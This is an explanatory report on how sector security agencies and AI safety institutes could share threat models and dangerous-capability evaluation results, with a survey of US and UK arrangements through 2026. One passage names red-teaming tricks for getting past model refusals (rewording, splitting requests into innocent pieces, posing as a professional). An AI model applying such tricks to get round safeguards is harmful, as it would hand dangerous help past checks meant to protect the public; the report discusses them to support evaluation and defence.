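# Linking sector security agencies with AI safety institutes: sharing domain risks and early capability signals

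## What sector agencies and AI institutes each know

Governments guard against weapons and attacks through sector agencies, public bodies that are each responsible for one kind of threat. Separate agencies cover chemical weapons, dangerous diseases, stolen nuclear material, and intrusions into computer networks. Since 2023, several governments have also set up AI institutes, which test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, often before the developer releases them.

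A sector agency has domain risk information, meaning it knows who attempts attacks, what routes they take, and which steps usually stop them. An AI institute knows what the newest models can do. It occasionally finds a capability signal, which is evidence that a model can do, or will soon be able to do, something that changes a threat. Linking the two means arranging for each to share what the other lacks.

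### The sector agencies

Eight bodies come up again and again in this work, four of them American, two British and two attached to treaties.

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Department of Defense, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and other critical services to defend their systems.
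- The Department of Energy's national laboratories include those that design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and they hold much of its expertise on nuclear materials.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and carry out biomedical research.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.
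- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the UK Ministry of Defence's science organisation, with long experience of defence against chemical and biological weapons.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and sends inspectors to chemical sites.
- The Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, in Geneva, is a handful of officials who help member states run their meetings and exchange reports. It has no inspectors.

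Unlike the other agencies' staff, NIH's scientists do not have the job of tracking attackers. They do have valuable knowledge of how laboratory biology goes right and wrong. NIH was still a founding member of TRAINS, the interagency group for testing AI models, along with the other three American bodies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the group as covering nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, among other fields.

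The agencies' knowledge is also uneven. Cyber agencies see attacks every day and can count them. Agencies that deal with chemical and biological weapons have few attempts to study, so they rely on intelligence, old cases and what their own scientists find difficult in the lab. When such an agency identifies the step at which attackers usually fail, it may be generalising from very little evidence, so an AI institute should ask how much evidence there is.

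### The AI institutes

In November 2023, the British government opened what GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute will not work on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described the change as a significant departure from the original mandate, but Kyle said the work would not change. This disagreement hardly matters for an exchange with sector agencies, since the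 renamed institute's mandate clearly covers weapons and cyberattacks.

The Biden administration founded the American institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he attacked "censorship and regulations" carried out in the name of national security, but he kept the testing. CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

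The third name came in autumn 2026. An executive order quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* required federal bodies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and by mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the documents that set up its work with other agencies use the older name, CAISI.

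Neither institute owns the models it tests, so both depend mainly on voluntary agreements with developers for access. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that by May 2026 the five largest American developers had all signed agreements with CAISI, which had completed more than 40 assessments. The center still had no permanent legal basis. A House committee advanced a bill to provide one that June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Microsoft made a similar agreement with UK AISI, and *Safer together*, an essay written before the institutes' first international meeting in November 2024, already mentions British and American agreements with several firms.

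The agreements are voluntary, which limits what an institute can promise an agency, since a developer that dislikes where its results end up can stop sending models. But they give the institutes access that sector agencies would struggle to get alone. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help). An agency official who asks the public version of a model a worrying question and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model could do without them, and someone may find a way around them.

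### One laboratory question

In a hypothetical case, an institute asks a new model why a chemical purification step keeps failing and how to rescue it. Most trained chemists miss the answer, but the model gets it right. This evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, has given the testers a clear result.

When a model correctly answers a question about purification, testers can conclude little about the threat from that result alone. If past attempts failed at purification, the model has removed the main obstacle. The answer changes little if every group gave up earlier because it could not buy the ingredients, or got through purification easily and failed when it tried to use what it had made. The testers cannot find out which of these happened by asking the model more questions. The agency's files may well contain that information, but the agency has not seen the model and does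 not know to look.

How much a model raises the risk of an attack depends partly on which step it helps with. In a made-up example, an attack has three steps, and a typical group that tries has a 0.8 chance of getting the materials, a 0.5 chance of making the weapon and a 0.05 chance of delivering it effectively. The chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 in 100. A model that made the second step certain would double the overall chance to 4 in 100. A model that was useless for the second step but raised the chance of effective delivery from 0.05 to 0.5 would increase the overall chance tenfold, to 20 in 100. A model with a middling score on delivery questions could therefore add more risk than one with a perfect score on manufacturing questions.

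When a model helps attackers with one step, their overall chance of success is multiplied by the new probability of completing that step divided by the old one. If half of all groups already complete a step, help with it can at most double the overall chance, however good the model is. An institute can at best estimate the new probability. Estimating the old one for real attackers, rather than for volunteers in a study, takes the kind of knowledge a sector agency has.

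The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are, and an honest agency would give ranges instead of single figures. A group that fails at the first step never reaches the third, so the agency has the most evidence about early obstacles and the least about late ones. If a model removes an early obstacle, past cases are only a weak guide to what would stop the next group.

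An agency records what it knows in a threat model, a written account of who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Who the actor is matters as much as the steps. A team of professional chemists might already have a 0.95 chance of completing the middle step, so an AI model could add almost nothing, while a beginner's chance might be near zero.

Most of the argument about dangerous capabilities depends on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines it a little differently, as the help a model gives beyond the person's existing knowledge. The difference matters when a beginner learns a procedure from a model that a search engine would have taught him the same day. He has learned a great deal, but the threat has barely changed. Measuring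 uplift properly requires a comparison group with ordinary tools, and evaluators have not settled how to do it. NIST released a first public draft for comment in November 2026, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

FedScoop reported on a real test similar to the invented one. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the American institute on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. The questions concern dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protective and harmful ends, since the same process can yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dual-use. The researchers had expected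 more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find this pattern.

These measurements are useful, but an official at a chemical weapons agency would still not know what to do with the 67% without knowing which questions the best models missed. The score is reassuring for now if the missed questions cluster around the step that defeats most attackers, but alarming if the models missed easy textbook questions and got the hard practical ones right. To find out, someone with access to both the list of questions and the threat model has to compare them.

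The finding about refusals belongs to a different kind of test, called red-teaming, in which testers probe a model or its safeguards as an attacker would, for example by rewording a refused request, splitting it into innocent pieces, or posing as a professional with a good reason to ask. The agency can help here too, because its specialists know which innocent-looking piece a real attacker would need. A tester with no knowledge of the field will try the tricks that chatbot users try.

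### Why the exchange must run both ways

Agencies and institutes need to share information in both directions. If an agency only gave the institute its threat models and left the testing to the experts, the tests would improve, but the results would stay with an institute that does not inspect chemical plants or patch networks. The agency would go on planning around obstacles that no longer stopped attackers.

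If the institute instead sent results to the agency but received no information from it, the institute would have to guess which questions to test. It would probably favour questions that are hard for scientists, because hard questions distinguish one model from the next. The agency would receive alarming scores about steps that never stopped anyone, and after a few of these its staff would reasonably stop reading them.

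The agency and the institute need to exchange information more than once, however good the first exchange is, because each answer changes the next question. When a model clears an obstacle, the agency has to work out which remaining obstacle now matters most, and the institute then has to test that one. Because there is little evidence on late steps, the agency may have to do new research to find out. A threat model written before the latest model release can be wrong by the time the institute turns it into a test.

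Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the institutes' mix of technical skill and closeness to government suits them to evaluations that involve national security. That seems right, provided that closeness to government includes access to what particular agencies know. The 2025 mandate gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, but much of what agencies know about real attempts is presumably classified. The May 2026 agreements support testing in classified settings, which at least makes it possible to combine what the agencies know with what CAISI knows.

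A sceptic will reply that staff at the agencies and institutes already meet. Each field has few specialists, many of them know each other, and an official who hears something worrying can call a colleague. On this view, a formal link adds forms, clearances and delay to informal contact that already works. It may even do harm, since Adan and colleagues warn that companies might be less willing to allow testing if they know the results will be shared more widely. They were writing about sharing between institutes in different countries, and they accept that much of it could go through informal channels. The same reasoning plausibly applies within one government.

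The doubt is reasonable where the material is open and staff stay in their jobs. In the United States, they have not stayed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center's director was out within days of his appointment in April 2026, that his successor resigned after a few months, and that other staff have left too. Informal contacts are lost with each departure. An informal contact also has no authority to pass on a classified file or a developer's confidential result, and the recipient has no duty to act on what he hears. A formal link is worthwhile to the extent that it provides what informal contacts lack. The sceptic is right about a link that only adds a monthly meeting to calls the same people already make.

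## Deciding what each side shares

Agencies and institutes need a written list of what each will share before they can exchange information regularly. Published lists cover parts of it. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with protecting AI developers from sabotage, proposes that American security agencies send those developers profiles of attackers, undisclosed software flaws and live alerts. The developers would send back incident reports and details of new attack methods. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer should report about a dangerous capability. Sector agencies and AI institutes need a longer list than either, because the first leaves out what models can do and the second covers information flowing in only one direction.

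### From agency to institute

An agency has six things that an institute could use.

- Threat models go to the people who design tests. They need the steps, the type of attacker and his resources, but not names or the origin of the information. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend treating states, criminals, terrorists and hacktivists separately. A threat model for chemical attacks may hold for years, while one for network intrusions may need revising several times a year. A thief who obtained a copy would have a list of routes, perhaps including some he had not considered.
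- The steps where attackers usually fail are part of the threat model, but they deserve separate handling because they are both the most useful part and the worst to lose. Test designers need to know the step, the reason for the failures and the number of cases behind the claim. Gekker and colleagues propose research of this kind on cyberattacks, to find out which missing capabilities hold attackers back and whether AI tools would supply them. The information goes out of date once a model, or an ordinary product, removes the obstacle.
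- Incident and intelligence summaries tell evaluators what attackers have actually done. For cyber operations, Gekker and colleagues find this knowledge scattered across reports that describe events in inconsistent ways. They suggest recording every case under the same headings, such as the capabilities used, the target and the outcome. An institute needs that record and hardly ever the report behind it, which could expose an informant if it leaked. Cyber cases age quickly, but an old chemical case stays useful because there are so few.
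- Expert time may be worth more than any document. A chemist who has watched many syntheses fail can read a model's answer and judge whether it would work. The institute needs a few days of this at short notice, usually just before a release. Little of it gets written down, so little can leak, although an expert's questions do reveal what worries him.
- Test facilities include laboratories, practice networks and rooms approved for secret work. An institute needs them when a written answer cannot settle whether a model's advice works. They matter most for nuclear threats, since, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The facilities stay useful for years, but a leaked booking calendar would show which threats the testers were working on that month.
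- A judgement of which results would matter tells the institute where to draw the line. Before a test, the agency writes down the result that would make it change its plans. One page is enough, and the agency has to revise it whenever its own defences change. A developer who saw that page could train a model to finish just below the line, so a leak would mainly damage the test.

### From institute to agency

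An institute can offer five things in return.

- Capability results go first to the analysts who maintain the threat model. They need scores for each task, a comparison with earlier models and ordinary tools, and a note of whether the safeguards were on. A single overall score, like the 67% on DualChem, is too little. The next release can make the results obsolete. A leak before release would tell attackers which model to wait for.
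- Trends across models help the officials who plan budgets and buy equipment. A graph of scores over two years is enough for them, and it ages slowly because each new model only adds a point. It would do little harm in public, since it says nothing about how to use any particular model.
- Weaknesses in safeguards matter most to the developer, who needs the full method in order to fix the problem. An agency needs much less: what kind of help gets through, how long the testers took to get it, and when the developer expects to have a fix. Anyone with an account could use a leaked method the same day. After the fix it loses most of its value, unless it also works on other companies' models.
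- Notice of coming models lets an agency reserve its specialists. The expected month and the fields in which the developer expects a jump are enough. Notice adds to lead time, the time between a warning and the moment the capability becomes widely available. It expires on release day. A leak would mostly hurt the developer, who might then stop giving notice.
- The limits of the tests should accompany every result. They cover what the testers left out, which tools the model had and how hard the testers tried. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may bring out more later. An official who does not know this will read "the model failed" as "the model can't". A list of gaps remains accurate until someone runs the missing tests, and an attacker who saw it would learn where nobody had looked.

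O'Brien and colleagues would keep a model's architecture, training data and training techniques out of capability reports, because rivals and thieves would want them. The reports should omit these details, since a sector agency can do its job without them.

### What developers have promised to tell governments

An institute learns much of this through its voluntary agreements with developers. The information developers have promised in writing to give governments is therefore a rough minimum for the second list.

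In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing" with governments and each other, a promise a company could keep without sharing anything. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the wording of the commitments was often vague and that nobody had created a way to monitor them.

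Developers later published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these on 65 criteria, including whether the company firmly commits to giving governments and other companies specified information. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. The grades measure published promises, and a company may tell officials less than it has promised, or much more.

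Google DeepMind lists what it would share with "appropriate government authorities", but it only aims to share it, and only if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a material risk to public safety. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. This at least specifies a trigger, but officials at CISA or NIH could not tell from it whether they would be notified.

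Anthropic's promise appears to date from before the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a different plan for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The company will identify the most worrying routes, develop recommendations for early detection and response, and share both with "policymakers". Of the promises, this may be the most useful to a sector agency, because it covers routes as well as scores. But "policymakers" is a vague term that could mean a senator's staff or a weapons laboratory.

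OpenAI promises to report incidents to "appropriate authorities" where the law requires it, and to consider other outreach where "advisable". A test that reveals a new capability may not count as an incident, because nothing has gone wrong. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test it, but did not name them.

None of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues commits to letting outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression, so an institute should not assume it may pass on whatever it finds. Because the companies' frameworks leave these terms out, the testing agreement has to state which agencies may receive results, in what detail and within how many days, and whether the developer may block a result or only comment on it. O'Brien and colleagues describe agreements in which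 agencies promise in return to use the information only for stated purposes and to keep it from competitors.

### Open, restricted and classified

Three grades are enough to begin with: open, restricted and classified. Anyone may read open material. Restricted material goes only to named recipients, though it is not legally secret. Classified material is legally secret, and only people with the right clearance may see it. Most items on the two lists have versions for more than one grade. A workable division might look like this.

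| Item | Open | Restricted | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Broad stages already in public literature | Steps and types of attacker, without cases | Cases, sources and little-known routes |
| Steps where attackers fail | Nothing | The broad stage to test first | The exact step and the evidence for it |
| Incident and intelligence summaries | Incidents already public | Standard records without names, dates or places | Source reports |
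| Expert time | Names of the agencies taking part | Experts' marks and comments on answers | Discussion of real cases |
| Test facilities | Their existence and general purpose | Test plans and booking calendar | Work with secret tools or weapons data |
| Which results would matter | The fact that thresholds exist | The threshold for each test | The agency's reasons and planned response |
| Capability results | Overall scores after release | Scores by task, before release | Answers with usable weapons detail |
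| Trends across models | Most graphs | Figures for unreleased models | Trends on secret tasks |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | General account after a fix | Type of weakness and effort needed | Working methods that yield weapons help |
| Notice of coming models | Announced releases | Expected month and fields | Usually nothing |
| Limits of the tests | Methods and effort | Tasks that nobody has tested | Gaps in tests of secret tasks |

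Classification law determines what must go in the last column. The organisers have more freedom with the restricted column, for which O'Brien and colleagues describe a range of existing rules. At the strict end, the American category of Protected Critical Infrastructure Information keeps material from most readers outside government and exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. The Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how far a document may be passed on, gives recipients more discretion. The strict rules suit details of an unfixed weakness in a safeguard, and a colour label is enough for a graph of trends.

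Officials have a reason to overclassify, since they may lose their jobs for marking a dangerous page open but will probably never hear about a harmless page they marked secret. Overclassification keeps harmless pages from test designers who lack clearances. Agencies can reduce this problem by classifying each paragraph separately or by writing a second version for uncleared readers. Gekker and colleagues similarly suggest giving AI companies unclassified information on how hostile states target their staff. Many items could also carry an expiry date. For example, advance notice of a model needs no protection after the model launches.

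### Raw material, a summary or a conclusion

The sender also has to choose whether to share raw material, a summary or a conclusion. Raw material is the case file or the full record of a test. A summary gives the main facts and how confident the sender is in them. A conclusion is what the sender thinks the recipient should do or believe, without the reasons. A shorter form usually exposes less if it leaks, but gives the recipient less to check.

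In a hypothetical case, an agency knows of twelve small groups that attempted an attack with three steps: getting the materials, making the weapon and delivering it. Two groups gave up trying to get the materials, eight got them but failed to make the weapon, and the last two made the weapon but failed to deliver it.

If the institute's staff can read all twelve files, they may notice that five of the eight groups that failed at the second step had copied the same faulty instructions. Those five failures show more about the instructions than about the difficulty of the step. The staff would then want to test whether a model spots the mistake, because such a model could have helped all five groups past it.

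A summary would give the institute the counts. Two of the ten groups got past the second step, a success rate of 0.2, so perfect help with that step could multiply a typical group's overall chance of success by at most five. Only two groups reached the third step, far too few to show how hard it is. The institute would learn about the shared instructions only if the summary's author mentioned them. Counting the five copies as one failure raises the success rate to two in six and lowers the largest possible effect from fivefold to threefold.

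An agency might share only a conclusion, such as "test the second step first". The institute could act on it the same day, and it is good advice for a first round of tests. But the institute's staff would not know that the conclusion rests on twelve cases, or that five of those are really the same case. If a model did well on the test, they could not estimate how much the threat had grown, and they would have to ask the agency which step to test next.

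The same losses occur when results go to an agency. An official who reads only that a new model "gives significant help" cannot tell whether the testers tried ten times or a thousand, or whether one of them disagreed. Anthropic calls a public risk report "significantly redacted" if readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Officials can apply the same test to a summary, and treat it as only a conclusion if it doesn't give the recipient enough information to disagree.

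Anthropic also has a partial remedy. When it significantly redacts a report on its most capable models, at least one outside reviewer reads a far fuller version and comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. An exchange could copy this by letting one person from the institute read the agency's files and tell colleagues whether the summary is fair, including whether it omits something important, without revealing what was left out. A summary checked this way seems the best compromise for routine use. Sharing only a conclusion is better reserved for urgent cases, with the summary to follow.

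### The objection that sharing creates a guide for attackers

An agency official might object to sharing threat models. A threat model is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread, and pooling it with test results makes it more dangerous. At present, a thief would have to steal from both organizations to get both. A combined file would give him the attack routes, the step at which each one usually fails, and the name of an AI model that helps with that step. More people would also have access to the file, including staff at an institute, and the American institute has had high turnover.

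Developers already accept part of this argument. Anthropic redacts information that someone could exploit to cause harm, and Microsoft, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, promises to take care over information hazards when it publishes results.

Sharing only conclusions removes most of the detail an attacker could use, but it does not remove the hazard. Under this arrangement, the agency tells the institute which step to test, the institute tells the agency how the model did, and neither sees the other's files. A thief who obtained the instruction "test the second step first" would still learn which step is hard. One such instruction reveals little, because an attacker would soon discover the difficulty anyway. But if the institute tests twenty steps and the agency marks each result as important or unimportant, the institute will have a list of the main obstacles.

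The agency could instead ask for tests of all twenty steps and never say which ones matter. This protects the threat model better but wastes many tests, which is acceptable for written questions but not for laboratory trials that take months. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. If the agency has picked the wrong steps, nobody at the institute can notice, and the developer may release the model anyway.

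Limits on sharing should depend on the threat. Defenders can often repair a software flaw once they know about it, and the details then lose much of their value to attackers, so cyber agencies can share fairly full summaries. Nobody can recall a route to a biological weapon once it has spread, and countermeasures may take years. For biological threats, the safer default is to share only conclusions and have one or two of the institute's staff read the files on the agency's premises. The agency should keep the only document that matches the routes to the test results.

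## Choosing which body runs the exchange

Once an agency and an institute have agreed on what to share, a host has to run the exchange. It obtains the model, calls in experts, sends the results to people who can use them, and settles disputes about what the results mean. Most of this is administration that a small office with good contacts can do well. But settling disputes takes authority, and in the United States the people with that authority have mostly not run the tests.

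Suppose the model in the earlier purification example is due for release in twenty days. Its output explains how to rescue the failing step, and the developer replies that any good textbook does too. The choice of host largely determines who must find out whether the step matters and who, if necessary, asks the developer to wait.

### Four possible hosts

The AI institute can chair a group of agencies. In the example, its testers notice the answer and phone the group's chemical weapons specialists, who compare it with their threat model. Each developer deals only with the institute, so fewer agreements have to be negotiated. Separate agreements between five developers and four agencies (one each for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats) would total 20. With the institute in the middle, there would be nine, five with developers and four with agencies. The institute can also test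 every field by the same methods, so officials can see whether a model is improving faster at chemistry or at hacking.

However, an institute that chairs the exchange has no power over the members. An agency with too few chemists can ignore the institute's phone call, and the institute cannot order the developer to wait. A small institute is also a bottleneck, because the same few people arrange the tests in every field, and all of that work slows if they leave.

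A security agency could lead the exchange instead and make the decisions. It already has cleared staff, secure rooms and many of the files that an institute would have to request, and ministers are used to acting on its warnings. If it employed a chemist, it could quickly settle the argument about the textbook. But a signals intelligence agency knows a lot about hacking and may know little about chemistry, so it might never ask the model the question that produced the worrying answer. Secrecy would also keep outside specialists from pointing out flaws in its tests. The agency may have a conflict of interest too. The NSA, for example, both spies and defends, so a model that finds software flaws is both a danger to it and a useful tool. Its officials might prefer not to disclose a capability that defenders would want to know about.

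A third possibility is a clearinghouse, a body that receives reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to those who can act. O'Brien and colleagues build their proposal for coordinated disclosure around one. A clearinghouse helps people who have found something but do not know whom to tell, such as university researchers, and its staff may notice that reports from two companies describe the same new ability. But someone has to recognise a result as worrying before reporting it. A tester who had never seen the threat model would mark the chemistry answer correct and move on, and the clearinghouse would receive no report. The clearinghouse also needs its own specialists to rank the reports, since without them it would delay each report by a few days without adding any assessment.

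Finally, each sector could have its own lead agency. Threat models would stay with the agencies that already hold them, and the officials who read a result would be responsible for acting on it. Trouble at one agency would not stop work in the other fields. But this arrangement needs the twenty agreements, and the agencies would compete for the few people who know how to test models. They would probably test the same model with different tools and amounts of effort, so nobody could compare their scores. Responsibility for some attacks would also be unclear. If a criminal used a model to break into an automated laboratory and then to make a pathogen there, the cyber agency and the health agency could each reasonably think the case belonged to the other.

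A government can combine these arrangements, and between 2024 and 2026 the United States tried parts of all four.

### The institute in the chair

The American government began with the AI institute as chair. On 20 November 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The founding members included the NSA, CISA, NIH, the Defense Department's digital and AI office and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. NIST announced that members would jointly develop new tests and assess national security risks, and would carry out red-teaming exercises, with each agency contributing its experts and facilities. The announcement did not give the group power to make decisions about models or require members to act on results.

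TRAINS survived a change of president and the institute's new name and mandate. By May 2026, it had participants from more than 10 agencies, which suggests that agencies found it worth their time but is only weak evidence that the exchange worked. NIST's account contains no example of a threat model or a defence that changed because of TRAINS.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave the group models to test before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that evaluators from other agencies can take part through TRAINS. A physicist from an Energy Department laboratory could therefore test an unreleased model, in a classified setting if necessary, without the department having to negotiate with the developer.

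CAISI has done all its testing so far with few resources. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the center lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, but credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. An exchange could work with a host this small if the member agencies supplied most of the specialists, but the center would still have to prepare the models, run the tests and explain the results.

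CAISI had little money and even less influence. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had apparently tested the model involved only days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, the center's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the outcome, which senior officials and business leaders fought over. The Commerce Department, CAISI's own parent, made the formal decision. The center lacked influence because nobody in government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to it, not because it sat in the wrong department.

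Parts of this account rely on unnamed sources, but it still shows that an institute's testers may do their work well and on time while other people make the decision without them. Anyone who chooses an institute to run the exchange should plan for that risk.

### The NSA gets the decision

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the lead on cyber threats. Section 3 allowed them 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to define a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose capabilities pass a threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work as follows.

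| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified cyber test | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's assistant for science and technology, and Commerce (through NIST) |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA director | The national cyber director, the science and technology assistant, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department |
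| Design a voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same officials as for the test |

Commerce, and through it CAISI, has input into how the test works, but the order does not name Commerce among those the NSA director consults before making the decision. The part of government with the most practice in testing unreleased models is therefore not guaranteed any input into what happens as a result of the test.

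Those consequences are modest. The order rules out any licence or permit for releasing a model, so a covered model only qualifies for voluntary steps. Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, the outside organisations that receive it early. A developer could offer only two days without breaking any rule. But the period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so agencies could have more than 30 days to prepare before an ordinary attacker can use it.

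The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system could miss risks because large developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also finds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves technical roles unclear, including who will develop the test.

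Some administration officials thought the order had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to a June Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A second team of testers may find what the first missed, but a developer would have to support both in the same few weeks before a release. If the teams disagreed about a model's cyber abilities, the order would favour the NSA's answer, whichever team had done the better test.

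Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI for national security. It directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to help companies secure their data centers and technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that this help could include shared information and joint testing. A developer could pass a capability signal to the NSA through this work without CAISI seeing it. The Hindustan Times report adds that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

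Together, the two documents make the NSA both an assessor of the models and a customer for them. Being a customer could improve its assessments, because people who use a model every day learn what it can do. It also gives the agency a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose products it assesses.

### What happened to CAISI's public reports

The same month, according to unnamed people in the Hindustan Times report, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. These people also said that White House officials had CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies.

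Later reporting confirms the halt, but not who ordered it. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking in August why the reports on models had ceased. NIST still released its draft guidance on measuring uplift that same month, but the center's findings about particular models were no longer published.

If the host cannot publish its assessments, an agency inside TRAINS may hardly be affected, since it can still receive results privately. A hospital or state health department without that access loses its main official source. The agencies also lose outside review, because independent chemists and security researchers can no longer read an assessment and point out that the test was too easy. The host then needs another way to get its methods checked, such as showing them to a few cleared specialists who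 do not work for it.

### From August to December 2026

In August, the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration has not published the framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration had declined to hand over key documents (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). An agency outside the framework therefore cannot look up whether it may receive a result, or from whom.

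Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The request follows fairly naturally from the order, because nobody can tell whether a model passes a threshold without testing it, and under a voluntary framework the developers choose which models to submit. A developer that underestimated its model might never ask for a test. But access to every model would also give the NSA an early view of abilities in chemistry and biology, which the order does not require it to assess.

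On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, and consumer, public interest and religious groups. Its charter reportedly gives it 120 days to write a report for the president on subjects including biosecurity and risks to the water supply. The vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

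The Force is mainly a policy committee and does not match any of the four hosts, but it could grow into a clearinghouse. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the Force's first meeting set up a committee on reporting and response, along with others on critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The charter also proposes to examine whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Because these are all incidents, a company whose model had learned to fix a failed chemical step would have nothing to report unless the rule also covered capability results.

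CISA was missing from the announcement, as Geller (2026) pointed out the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The Force is supposed to work with critical infrastructure operators, and without CISA it would lose useful contacts among them. The omission may be less serious than it first appeared, because the charter has the Force coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. Still, the department may send a policy official when the other members need someone who knows how a water utility applies a software patch.

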